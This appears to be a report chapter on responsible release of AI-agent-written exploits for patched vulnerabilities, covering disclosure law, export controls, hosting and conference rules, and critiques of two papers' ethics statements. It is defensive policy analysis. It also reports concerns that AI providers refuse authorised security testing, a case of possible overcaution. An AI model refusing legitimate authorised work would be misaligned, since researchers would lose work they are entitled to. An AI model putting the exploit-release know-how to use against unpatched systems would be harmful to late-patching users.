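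AI companies have used both open publication and near-total secrecy for discoveries in cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so outsiders could study them without putting anyone at risk.

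The companies treated a later discovery very differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public, but advise everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

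The difference between July and December makes sense if the test is whether anyone relies on the broken system. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so programmers cannot patch them. Replacing the affected cryptography takes much longer than updating a web application, so a 30-day embargo would be of little use. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, having originally planned on several years.

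Even so, the statement reveals to other researchers that the weaknesses exist, that AI models can find them, and that they do not affect the new post-quantum standards. Madhavapeddy's argument about rumours of bugs applies here, although finding a new result in mathematics is presumably much harder than finding a path traversal flaw. Secrecy also disadvantages defenders, who must spend money on an urgent change without being able to judge the danger themselves. The statement sets no date for publishing the methods. Setting one, or tying publication to an event such as completing a certain share of the migration, would make it easier to hold the companies to account.

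Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer and co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, argues that responsible disclosure is essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, because people need time to assess it and prepare (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Goldwasser also argues that the research itself should continue without slowing, because cryptography earns trust by surviving attempts to break it, and because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If legitimate researchers stop, their adversaries may carry on.

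This is a convincing argument against a general halt to research, and Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser in their statement. But the last point also limits how long secrecy can work. When others are likely to make the same discovery, withholding it helps only if defenders use the extra time to replace the weak systems. The open scrutiny that Goldwasser praises also requires outsiders to see the findings eventually.

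The argument is weaker for n-day exploits. Publishing an attack on a cipher lets experts learn whether the cipher is sound, but the old version of a patched program is already known to be vulnerable.

### A commitment that reveals nothing yet

A cryptographic commitment lets a team prove later that it had certain files on a certain date, without showing them now. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find two files with the same string. To commit to a file *m*, the team picks a long random number *r* and publishes

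c = H(r ‖ m),

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two together. Later it releases *r* and *m*, and anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with *c*. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, someone who suspected that a short report concerned a missing authorisation check in Lunary could hash likely versions of the text and look for a match.

Anthropic publishes commitments to the vulnerabilities that its models, including Mythos Preview, find in other people's software. Each entry in its public ledger contains a SHA-3-512 hash of the finding. Until the company has told the maintainer, the entry shows only the hash and a date, and more details are added as disclosure proceeds. Attackers learn almost nothing from an early entry, but the company can later show that it already had the finding when it published the hash.

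The date comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company notes that it can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. Outsiders can therefore rely only on the day the hash became public, which in this case could be months later. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that the ledger opened on 22 May and wasn't updated until about the start of September, when Anthropic added a backlog of findings. Posting each hash promptly, somewhere the team can't change the date, would avoid the problem.

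A commitment also doesn't prove the finding is correct. A dishonest team could publish a thousand guesses as hashes and later reveal only the ones that turned out right. Readers can detect this if the team has to account for every entry. In September, Garrity counted 245 withdrawn findings among the ledger's 2,736, about 9%. Leaving them visible makes the ledger more credible.

The status labels are a less reliable measure of progress. By 2 November the ledger had grown to 7,349 entries, and Anthropic had marked 217 of them as fixed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Only 15 more entries were marked as fixed than in September. Yet Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patched flaws on the same date, so the ledger's labels either lag behind or use a stricter definition of "fixed".

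Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why, can go further. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar et al., 2023) produced such proofs for known flaws in real programs, including Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that exposed private data. A reader could verify that some input triggered the flaw, but wouldn't learn what the input was. The method takes specialist work for each program, so it isn't yet practical for hundreds of CVEs in 22 programming languages.

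For an n-day package, an ordinary commitment is most useful alongside another form of release. A team that delays publication can print the hash of the complete package in its paper. When the package comes out, readers can confirm that it is the package evaluated in the paper and that no unfavorable cases have been removed. The team has to keep *r* and an exact copy of the files, because changing even one character makes the commitment impossible to open.

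### After release

Every form of release leaves the team with some duties, the first of which is to be reachable. A maintainer who discovers that a package works against the latest version needs an answer within a day or two, so the contact should be a group address that at least two people read.

The team should also number each version of the package and record what changed and why. If a new version corrects a verifier, other researchers need to know which published results relied on the faulty one. Each version should come with a digital signature or a hash from the team's own website, so that users can tell the real package from a doctored copy. Code-sharing sites don't vet exploits, and some supposed proofs of concept contain malware aimed at whoever runs them.

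People will request removals for very different reasons, and the team can treat them fairly more easily if it has decided in advance how to respond. It should remove personal data and live passwords immediately. If a maintainer reports that the patch is broken, the team should take the exploit down while it checks, since a temporary removal does researchers little harm. A vendor that objects only to the publicity has a much weaker claim. The team can keep a public list of requests and outcomes, leaving out any detail that would expose someone.

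Withdrawal works best within hours of a mistake, before many people have downloaded the files. After that, copies are likely to exist in other people's repositories, in web archives and in the training data of AI models. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) studied face-recognition datasets that their makers had withdrawn. Researchers kept using the datasets in new papers, partly through copies and modified versions that remained online. Some probably did not know about the withdrawal, so a notice at the original address explaining what the team removed and why is better than a dead link.

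Withdrawing an exploit late can still make it harder to find by chance and stop the team's own site from supplying new users. If copies have spread, helping defenders is usually more effective than trying to remove the copies. When attackers stole the security company FireEye's attack tools in 2020, the company published more than 300 rules and other countermeasures so that organisations could detect or block the tools. A research team could prepare detection rules for its most dangerous exploits before release, store them separately, and publish them as soon as it learns of a leak.

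## Laws, hosting rules, conference requirements and custom

The law, the hosting site's terms and the requirements of any conference a team submits to may limit which form of release it can choose. Guidance such as the Menlo Report is binding only when lawmakers, a hosting site or a conference adopts it. Few rules deal specifically with publishing an exploit for a patched flaw. Most computer crime laws concern breaking into other people's systems, and most duties to report flaws fall on companies that sell software.

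### Laws on making and sharing exploits

Many countries make it a separate offence to supply tools for computer crime, and liability usually depends on what the supplier intends or believes. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who distribute a program designed mainly for attacks on computer systems, if they intend someone to use it that way. Germany's law on such tools alarmed security researchers when it took effect in 2007, but the Federal Constitutional Court explained two years later that it does not cover ordinary dual-use tools.

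British law is stricter on paper. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, people commit an offence if they supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for a computer crime, even if they hope nobody will. A team that publishes an exploit and writes in its paper that attackers will probably use it comes close to stating that belief. Under their guidance, prosecutors are to consider whether a tool has legitimate uses, which should protect most research but does not guarantee immunity.

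China has the most specific rules on publication. Its *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since September 2021, apply to companies and individuals in China who find, collect or publish vulnerabilities. As issued, they include these conditions:

- Nobody may publish a vulnerability before the vendor offers a fix, unless the authorities have assessed the case and agreed.
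- Whoever publishes a vulnerability must publish the fix or protective measures at the same time.
- Nobody may publish or supply programs made specifically for exploiting vulnerabilities to endanger networks.
- Nobody may give unpublished vulnerability information to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's vendor.
- During major national events, publication needs the consent of the Ministry of Public Security.

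A Chinese team could probably describe the Lunary flaw, since the maintainers have fixed it, but it is less clear whether the team could publish the exploit. The ban on exploit programs refers to activities that endanger networks, so a PoC meant for research may fall outside it, but the authorities decide what the ban covers. The ban on sharing information abroad also affects international teams. If an agent working on a known flaw finds a new one, a team member in Beijing is allowed to report it to the foreign vendor but not to share it with a co-author in Boston.

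Copyright may also restrict publishing the environment. Open-source licences generally let people redistribute old versions if they keep the licence text and meet conditions such as supplying the source code. Commercial licences usually don't, so a team that reproduces a flaw in a commercial product may be free to publish its own exploit but not a container that includes the product. The team can instead publish instructions for building the container, and users can supply their own licensed copy of the product.

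### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from December 2027.

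These duties do not bind a university team that publishes research without selling a product. The Act lets anyone report a vulnerability voluntarily, and its preamble excludes flaws found in good-faith testing from mandatory reporting. The Act does not cover volunteers who develop open-source software non-commercially. Foundations that support software for commercial use have lighter duties than manufacturers.

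A release can still trigger a manufacturer's 24-hour deadline for giving a warning. If attackers start using a published exploit on a Friday evening and the manufacturer learns of it that night, the warning is due on Saturday. A team can spare affected manufacturers weekend work by publishing early in the working week and telling them the date in advance.

### Export controls

Export controls can make restricted access legally harder than full publication. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013, its members added controls on software that generates, controls or delivers "intrusion software", and on technology for developing intrusion software. The agreement defines intrusion software as software that avoids monitoring tools or defeats a computer's protective measures, and that also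 either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

The controls cover the tools and know-how used to produce intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. The Lunary exploit probably would not meet the definition, because it sends a request that the server fails to check and so has no protective measure to defeat. The Android exploits that Shehada and Qian's agent wrote come much closer to meeting it, since they get past defences built into the operating system. A system specialised in writing such exploits, or a log explaining how to develop one, could therefore fall under the controls.

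In the United States, export controls generally don't apply to software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction, and the EU has a similar exemption for material in the public domain. A package that a team sends only to approved applicants does not qualify. Sending it to an applicant abroad may count as an export, and under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague within the United States can count as one too. In 2017, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added an exemption for sharing technology with people who are fixing a vulnerability. This helps a team that reports a vulnerability to a maintainer, but it may not cover sending the package to a foreign researcher who wants it for a benchmark.

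US rules also allow many exports of this kind without an individual licence, depending on the destination and the recipient. A team that plans to restrict access should ask its university's export-control office before accepting foreign applicants. It should not publish a dangerous exploit just to avoid export paperwork.

### Protection for good-faith research in the United States

The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers unauthorised access and damage to computers. A team that attacks only its own virtual machine faces little legal risk under it. The risk is greater if an agent reaches someone else's server, for example because of a wrong address.

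In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing designed to avoid harm, where the researcher uses the results mainly to improve the security of the products concerned. It gives researchers no legal rights. Companies can still sue them, and state prosecutors can still bring charges under state law.

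A second protection is an exemption from copyright law, which normally forbids bypassing digital locks on software. The Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions every three years, and the current one for good-faith security research runs until October 2027. It covers bypassing a lock but not giving others a tool to do so. An exploit that also removes copy protection could therefore be legal to use in the laboratory but illegal to publish.

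Both measures concern how researchers obtain their results, and neither gives a general right to publish exploits. A team that has done all its work on its own machines mostly doesn't need either measure.

### State AI laws

American states have begun to regulate the companies that develop the most capable AI models, and some of these laws mention cyberattacks. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten bills in seven states. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), it reports that four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten regulates security researchers or makes them liable, and none contains a safe harbour, a provision protecting good-faith, authorised research that uses one of these models.

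The bills instead require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks. A Michigan bill and an Illinois bill that has stalled in committee count any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" among these risks. Neither distinguishes a criminal from a tester with written permission. California's law and several others cover only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That would exclude most work directed by a person, but might include an agent that tests a system overnight with the system owner's permission.

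Connecticut's law avoids the problem by defining a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, so an authorised test is not a cyberattack. Disclose.io recommends this wording to other states but notes that it does not provide a safe harbour, because a developer can still treat the test as misuse and block it.

Ordinary research falls far below the thresholds in these bills, which are typically more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Disclose.io is concerned about an indirect effect, that a company that must document how it prevents catastrophic cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. Claude Fable refused such a request from Madhavapeddy.

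Disclose.io presents this effect as an inference and acknowledges that AI companies were already refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. Comparing refusals of the same authorised tasks before and after a law took effect would help to test the inference, although companies also change their models and filters for other reasons. The missing safe harbour matters little to a team with a finished package, but more to a maintainer who wants to check the team's work with a hosted model and may have to use an open-weight one instead.

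### What GitHub and Hugging Face allow

In March 2021, attackers were breaking into large numbers of Microsoft Exchange email servers through newly disclosed flaws. Microsoft released patches on 2 March. Eight days later, the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub removed it within hours, saying the code targeted a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were exploiting.

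Some researchers objected that Microsoft was protecting its own product, since GitHub hosted many exploits for other companies' software. Others replied that tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched. Removal was reasonable because eight days is a short time to update an email server and the PoC needed only small changes to work. But GitHub's rules at the time did not make clear when it would remove a PoC, so nobody could tell whether it would have treated a competitor's flaw the same way.

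GitHub published draft rules in April 2021, invited comments and adopted a revised version in June. The policy explicitly permits dual-use security tools and research on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits. It forbids using GitHub to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malware from a repository or controlling infected machines through it. In rare cases of widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict a particular exploit to disrupt an attack that is using the site to deliver it. It would usually require visitors to log in, and would remove the code only as a last resort. Owners can appeal.

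GitHub also recommends that owners describe potentially harmful content in the README and give a contact for complaints in a SECURITY.md file. A team can do both in a few minutes.

GitHub's policy clearly allows an n-day reproduction package. It might also allow much more dangerous material, because it does not require owners to wait for a patch or warn the maintainer. A collection like Exploitarium, which contains exploits for undisclosed flaws, does not automatically violate it. GitHub's permission is therefore weak evidence that a release is responsible.

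Hugging Face has general rules against malicious content but, unlike GitHub, no detailed passage on dual-use research. It hosts security datasets, including CyberGym's, but a publisher has less policy text to cite if Hugging Face objects. The site also scans uploaded files for malware, so it may flag a harmless research archive that contains exploit code.

Hugging Face makes restricted access easy to set up. The owner of a dataset can require users to log in, share their contact details and accept conditions, and can approve requests automatically or by hand. Automatic approval mainly gives the owner a list of people to notify if something goes wrong, so a team that wants to keep an exploit from attackers has to review the requests itself.

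### Ethics and sharing rules at four conferences

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and acceptance at a leading one can establish a young researcher's career, so organisers can influence what authors release. They call the material behind a paper, such as code, data and scripts, its "artifacts", and a reproduction package consists entirely of artifacts. The table compares the most recent requirements of the four leading security conferences and includes the 2026 rules of USENIX Security.

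| Conference | Ethics statement | Sharing artifacts | Reasons accepted for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Required in every paper | Required | Licences, harm to people studied, or attack methods that others could use before defences are in place |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Strongly encouraged | Required where possible | Licences, harm to people studied, or "adversarial risk" |
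| ACM CCS 2026 | Required if the work raises ethical concerns, including any analysis of real vulnerabilities | Required if the main results depend on them | Licences, disclosure still under way, safety, or the risk of releasing attack methods too early |
| NDSS 2027 | Optional | Strongly encouraged | No reason needed |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | A form for every submission, and a section in accepted papers | Strongly encouraged | No reason needed |

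Conference rules change quickly. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), for the August 2026 meeting, required an appendix with a stakeholder analysis and the authors' reasons for publishing. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 meeting, no longer requires the appendix. The organisers now expect work that uses established methods to need little ethical analysis, and want authors and reviewers to concentrate on new or substantial risks. They still refer authors to the 2026 guidelines, but as advice.

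The same guidelines have more influence at ACM CCS, whose *Call for Papers* adopts them as its guide to community standards and requires an ethics section in papers that analyse real vulnerabilities. The organisers want authors to weigh the risks and benefits themselves. They don't require approval from a university ethics board, and they don't treat it as sufficient.

The NDSS Symposium makes an ethics section optional, but can reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific merit. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy required an ethics section in every submission for its 2026 meeting. It now asks every author to fill in an ethics field when registering a paper, even if the answer is "None".

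All four conferences also have rules or guidance on telling vendors about vulnerabilities. Under USENIX's guidelines, authors should do this as soon as they find the flaw, unless there is a convincing ethical reason to wait. The IEEE symposium requires it by the date when authors must answer reviewers' questions. For an n-day package, these rules apply mainly to any new vulnerabilities the agents found. The IEEE symposium also tells authors to leave full CVE identifiers out of submitted papers, to preserve anonymity. A team whose whole subject is a list of CVEs should ask the organisers how to handle this.

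### When a duty to share conflicts with a duty to limit harm

A team that publishes exploits written by an AI system may put users who haven't yet patched their software at risk, but if it withholds them without a good reason, a conference may reject its paper. In 2026, USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* allowed the conference to reject a paper, even after conditional acceptance, if its authors failed to share their artifacts. A committee checked that the promised files were online, and according to secartifacts' *Submission instructions*, the organisers would withdraw acceptance if they weren't.

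In its 2026 call for artifacts, USENIX gave zero-day exploits as an example of something authors might have to withhold, but it still expected them to share the rest. The rules were less clear about n-day exploits. The main 2026 rules allowed authors to withhold attack methods that others could misuse "before defenses are deployed". If a patch exists but half the users have not installed it, the defence is only partly deployed, so authors could argue for either withholding or sharing the exploit. The 2027 exemption for "adversarial risk" is broader and better suited to cases where users have not yet installed a patch.

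Private review is often the best compromise. For 2027, USENIX asks authors to share private artifacts with reviewers if they can, and to list those artifacts in the paper's open-science appendix. Reviewers must keep them confidential, and ACM CCS can ban a reviewer who misuses them. CCS also encourages authors to submit partial, synthetic or redacted versions when they can't share everything. The team in the example could publish its environments and a verifier that works without the exploit, and show the exploits only to reviewers.

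Anonymous review makes it harder to share exploits securely with reviewers. Authors must use links that do not track visitors, so they cannot know who has opened the files, and anyone who obtains the link may be able to download the exploits. Encrypting the files and putting the password in the confidential submission would reduce this risk without identifying the reviewers.

The delay before publication is usually less of a problem. Both 2027 rounds of USENIX Security leave 100 days between the submission deadline and the decision, and the organisers expect public artifacts to be available on acceptance. Even a flaw fixed on the day of submission would therefore have had a patch for more than 90 days by then. If updates reach users more slowly, the team can ask for an exemption. Embargoing the paper until the conference opens may not help, because the organisers offer embargoes for papers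 and do not mention artifacts.

A requirement to keep artifacts public permanently can conflict with the duty to correct mistakes. USENIX made acceptance in 2026 conditional on the artifacts remaining public, but a team may need to take an exploit down if a patch turns out to be faulty. The rest of the package would stay available if the team put the exploits in a separate archive and told the organisers in advance when it might withdraw them.

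### How people who write PoCs decide

Many exploits are never submitted to a conference, and their developers follow unwritten customs. For *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had developed at least one PoC from start to finish. The interviewees included penetration testers, independent researchers, consultants and company founders from five continents. The researchers found them through social media, conferences, colleagues and other participants. Most interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes, and two researchers independently coded all the transcripts by theme.

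The participants disagreed about what counts as a PoC. Some accepted a simple crash, while others wanted automated code that anyone could run with the same result. One described the ideal as typing in an address and gaining complete control of the machine, and said that such weaponised code was the most fun to write. Al Alsadi and colleagues point out that pride in their work can lead people to make an exploit more dangerous than a demonstration requires. A team that rewards an AI agent for the most reliable or most powerful exploit creates a similar pressure.

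Several participants wait for a patch before publishing. One then gives users a few months to update. Another holds back weaponised exploits for "a year or two", far longer than any current disclosure deadline. A third doubts that a patch offers enough protection, and stepped back from the work after an exploit reached the wrong people and several organisations suffered attacks.

The title comes from a participant who compared an exploit to a knife, which can feed a family or kill someone. On this view, the person who uses the tool is responsible for the result. Al Alsadi and colleagues interpret the comparison as a way for developers to cope with the possibility of misuse. The comparison is incomplete as an argument for publishing, because a knife maker has little idea which customer is dangerous, while someone publishing an exploit for a widely used, mostly unpatched server can predict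 misuse with some confidence. Other participants set different limits, and one called it irresponsible to give weapons to people who can't handle them.

Vendors' behaviour strongly influenced these decisions. One participant reported a flaw to Microsoft, heard nothing useful and put the script online. They say a patch arrived three days later. Another avoids mentioning deadlines in a first message because companies may take this as a threat and call their lawyers. A third rarely gives vendors working code because they have heard of exploits that appeared online days after someone submitted them. Some prefer to report flaws through a national coordination centre, which they trust more than the vendor.

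Al Alsadi and colleagues conclude that vendor responsiveness is the main factor in disclosure decisions. Their interviews make it plausible that responsiveness matters, but the recollections of 16 people can't establish that it matters most. The sample probably favours people who like to talk about their work, and all 16 were men. The researchers verified many participants' experience through public records or demonstrations, but couldn't verify much of what they said about their motives. The study also covered only exploits that people had deliberately written. A team with hundreds of AI-written exploits may behave differently, because it has no relationship with most of the vendors and one unhelpful reply is unlikely to change its plans for the whole package.

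The study's recommendations include acknowledging reports within 48 hours and giving legal protection to good-faith researchers. Two participants said they had avoided some PoC work or publication because of legal or cultural pressure. Al Alsadi and colleagues would base protection on the researcher's intent and choice of target rather than how sophisticated the exploit is. That would cover research on private copies well, but intent is a weaker guide to publication because a well-meant release can still help an attacker.

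### Written, practised and enforced norms

The written norms for publishing exploits often differ from the norms people follow and from those that are enforced. People may ignore a written norm or follow one that nobody enforces.

| Norm | Where it is written | What people do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the maintainer about a new flaw before publishing | Conference rules and many organisations' policies | Common, but some skip it or give up on unresponsive vendors | Conferences, for papers submitted to them |
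| Wait for a patch | China's 2021 rules and some organisations' policies | Several of the interviewed developers do | The Chinese authorities; elsewhere, rarely anyone |
| Wait until users have had time to install the patch | A few organisations' policies | Varies from no wait to two years | Almost nobody |
| Share the artifacts behind a paper | USENIX Security and CCS rules | Common, but teams leave out different parts | Reviewers and artifact committees |
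| Discuss the ethics of a paper | All four conferences' rules, with different force | Once uncommon, now widespread | Reviewers, ethics committees and chairs |

Conferences are the most visible enforcers of both their own requirements and custom, and *Reflection, Education, Consistency* describes how they took on this role. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) analysed 99 calls for papers from the four conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, half of them senior figures, most of whom had chaired programme or ethics committees. USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in 2013, in a single sentence. By 2024, about 22% of papers at the four conferences contained ethics-related terms. The IEEE symposium and USENIX Security set up ethics committees in 2022, partly in response to the dispute over the deliberately flawed Linux changes. These committees advise on papers that reviewers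 flag, and the programme chairs make the final decision.

When USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory for 2025, more than 20% of submissions in the first round were rejected, mainly because the section was missing. The conference enforced its written rule strictly, but checking that a paper has the section doesn't show whether its authors behaved well. Several of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees warned that too much regulation encourages box-ticking, such as having a language model write the ethics section. They also complained that requirements differ between conferences and change from year to year. Hantke and colleagues describe USENIX Security as the only one of the four conferences that made the section compulsory, but the calls for papers they collected end with 2025, before the IEEE symposium's 2026 requirement.

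Legal enforcement can also overlook the behaviour that matters most to users. In November 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer followed ordinary coordinated disclosure practice by privately reporting Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used logging library, to the library's maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation. In December, China's industry ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

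Giving people time to install a fix would help late patchers most, but this norm has the weakest enforcement. Conferences could add it to their conditions for sharing exploits, but they often see the work too late. While a paper is under review, authors may post a preprint, and USENIX's 2026 rules also let them disclose vulnerabilities publicly. Rejecting the paper doesn't protect people still running the old version if the exploits are already on GitHub.

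## Writing and judging the ethics statement

A useful ethics statement lets readers check a team's reasons for publishing. The CVE-Genie and TAILOR papers each include a statement and describe their methods in enough detail for readers to test parts of it.

### Two statements compared

Ullah and colleagues defend the release in two sentences in the conference version of the CVE-Genie paper, and at greater length in the extended version. They argue that the exploits are safe to publish because every CVE already had a public patch. They accept that attackers could use the system too, but want to "level the playing field" for defenders. They cite the Menlo principle of beneficence and conclude that the benefits exceed the harms.

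The statement that He and colleagues wrote for TAILOR in September 2026 covers more ground.

| Subject | CVE-Genie | TAILOR |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | Every CVE had a public patch | Every CVE was already public; nothing on patches |
| People affected | Defenders, toolmakers and attackers | Maintainers, users, researchers, defenders, artifact evaluators and model providers |
| Safety of the experiments | Not mentioned | Attacks confined to local containers; three unsafe replays refused |
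| Dangerous exploits | No review mentioned | Review of each PoC, with the option to withhold some and record why |
| Passwords and session data | Not mentioned | Removed before release |
| Newly found flaws | Not mentioned | Coordinated disclosure if future use reveals any |
| Benefits against harms | Benefits judged greater | Both described, with no overall verdict |
| Fairness to late patchers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
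| Logs as training data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Some of the gaps in CVE-Genie's ethics statement matter little. According to the methods section, each run took place in a fresh virtual machine, so the experiments themselves put nobody at risk. The lack of a review of individual exploits is more serious, because the 428 reproduced vulnerabilities range from trivial to severe. Ullah and colleagues also assert their verdict on benefits and harms without estimating either, although beneficence calls for a systematic assessment of both.

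TAILOR's statement is better, but most of it is promises. TAILOR replays exploits to confirm that they work, and it blocked three replays because the scripts contained unsafe shell commands. He and colleagues report no other results for their safeguards. Blocking those replays protected the team's own machines, but it doesn't show whether the other exploits are safe to publish. The team also doesn't explain who reviews the PoCs, what would count as excessive risk, or how many PoCs they have withheld so far.

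The order of events is also unclear. He and colleagues promise to review each PoC before release, but they had already put the full reproduction logs online when they wrote the paper. A log nearly always contains the exploit, so the review protects people only if it took place before the logs went online.

A team would need to write very little about each exploit. For example, the paper's appendix prints the whole attack for CVE-2024-43409, a flaw in the publishing program Ghost that lets anyone who knows a newsletter member's ID unsubscribe that person. The harm is slight and the IDs are hard to guess, so printing the attack was probably reasonable. One line giving that reason and the date of the fix would have let readers judge for themselves. With a template, a team could write 100 such lines in a day or two.

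### Did every CVE have a patch?

CVE-Genie's case for releasing the exploits depends on the claim about patches, but the selection criteria do not support that claim. For the main study, Ullah and colleagues accepted a CVE if its entry linked to source code on GitHub, or if it named affected versions whose source code was public. They give a patch as one example of a suitable link, but do not list it as a requirement. In the conference version, they add that they included every CVE in the official list that met the source-code condition, regardless of operating system, programming language or type of flaw.

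They also state no patch requirement for the 60 CVEs they used to choose their models. They state one only for the 15 CVEs they used to test the system's design, which had to have complete information, including a link to the code change that fixed the flaw. If every CVE in the study had come with such a link, they would not have needed to select for it.

This does not prove that the team released exploits for unfixed flaws. They may have filtered out unpatched flaws and forgotten to say so. A project can also fix a flaw in a new version without anyone linking the code change to the CVE entry. The team could settle the question by adding the first fixed version and its release date to each entry in the dataset. Outsiders could do the same, since the logs are public, but they would have to research up to 428 flaws.

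Even if every flaw had a patch, attackers could still use the exploits against people who had not installed it. Ullah and colleagues overlook this in both versions of their paper. In the extended version, they write that choosing patched CVEs prevents attackers from using the exploits against people's systems. In the conference version, they write that their exploits do not "aid attacks against unpatched systems", which is true only if "unpatched" means that no patch exists.

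The age of the flaws would have been a better argument. The newest CVEs in the study date from May 2025, so they were about four months old when the extended version first appeared and 18 months old by the conference in November 2026. Many users will have updated in that time. Readers can check the dates, which also help identify which exploits deserve another review.

TAILOR's criteria do not require a patch, and He and colleagues do not claim otherwise. For the 111 CVEs they collected themselves, they required a public entry, an identifiable affected version and available source code. The other 89 came from CVE-Genie's dataset and may include unpatched flaws if that dataset does. Forty-nine of the 200 CVEs became public in 2026, at most nine months before the paper, and TAILOR reproduced 30 of them. The ethics statement gives no patch dates, which matter most for these recent flaws.

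### Gaps in both statements

Neither team discusses justice. He and colleagues list users among the people affected but don't separate those who can update from those who can't. Both teams describe benefits for defenders and researchers in general, but neither asks whether the people who bear the risk will benefit.

Both ethics statements also omit the use of logs to train models. Ullah and colleagues count this use as a benefit elsewhere in the extended version, but their ethics statement doesn't mention that attackers could train models in the same way. The TAILOR paper, by He and colleagues, doesn't discuss training, although its logs are probably better training material than CVE-Genie's because most of TAILOR's agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model than the two behind CVE-Genie.

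These two papers discuss ethics more openly than most. Of the 1,154 security papers from 2024 that Sri Ramulu and colleagues reviewed, 839 did not discuss ethics at all, though many were theoretical and had little reason to. Some of the others mentioned following ethical guidelines only in general terms, without naming them. Sri Ramulu and colleagues also point out that authors often leave much of their ethical discussion out of the published paper. A team may therefore have considered an issue that its statement omits, but a reviewer has good reason to ask about it.

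### An invented release of 100 CVEs

Suppose a team has reproduced 100 CVEs and must decide what to publish. The example is invented except for the share of flaws with no earlier PoC, 46%, which Ullah and colleagues report in the conference version. The team sorts the flaws by how long the main distributions have had the fix, whether an equally good exploit is already public, and how many vulnerable systems an outsider can reach.

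| Group | CVEs | Environment and verifier | Exploit | Agent log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix over 90 days old, equally good exploit already public | 48 | Public | Public | Public if randomly chosen, otherwise a summary |
| Fix over 90 days old, no public exploit, a few hundred exposed systems | 27 | Public | Depends on the estimate below | Summary |
| Fix over 90 days old, no public exploit, thousands of exposed systems | 9 | Public if a test shows little help to attackers | Shown privately to reviewers | Summary |
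| Fix less than 90 days old | 12 | Delayed | Delayed, then sorted again | Delayed |
| No fix that people can install | 4 | Withheld | Sent privately to the maintainer | Withheld |

Six of the 12 recently fixed flaws have no public exploit, which brings the total without one to 46. The verifiers check only for the effect of an attack, so they don't reveal how to carry it out. To let outsiders audit the work, the team draws 20 logs at random from all 100. It cleans and publishes those from the first group, and an independent reviewer reads the others in private. The paper counts all 100 flaws in its totals but does not name the four without a fix, for which the team publishes a cryptographic commitment.

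### Estimating the added harm

For each exploit, the team can make a rough estimate of the harm that publication would add:

added harm = N × Δp × L.

*N* is the number of exposed systems, and Δ*p* is how much the release raises each system's chance of being successfully attacked over the next year. *L* is the average loss per attack.

The team also needs to estimate the benefit of publishing the exploit when the environment and verifier are already public. It guesses that 40 other teams would each save two hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, or $8,000 in total. If an equally good exploit is already public, most of those teams could use it instead, so the benefit falls to about $2,000.

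The table gives a typical flaw from each of the first three groups.

| Flaw | Exposed systems | Increase in chance of attack | Loss per attack | Added harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good exploit already public | 1,000 | 0.01 percentage points | $5,000 | $500 | $2,000 |
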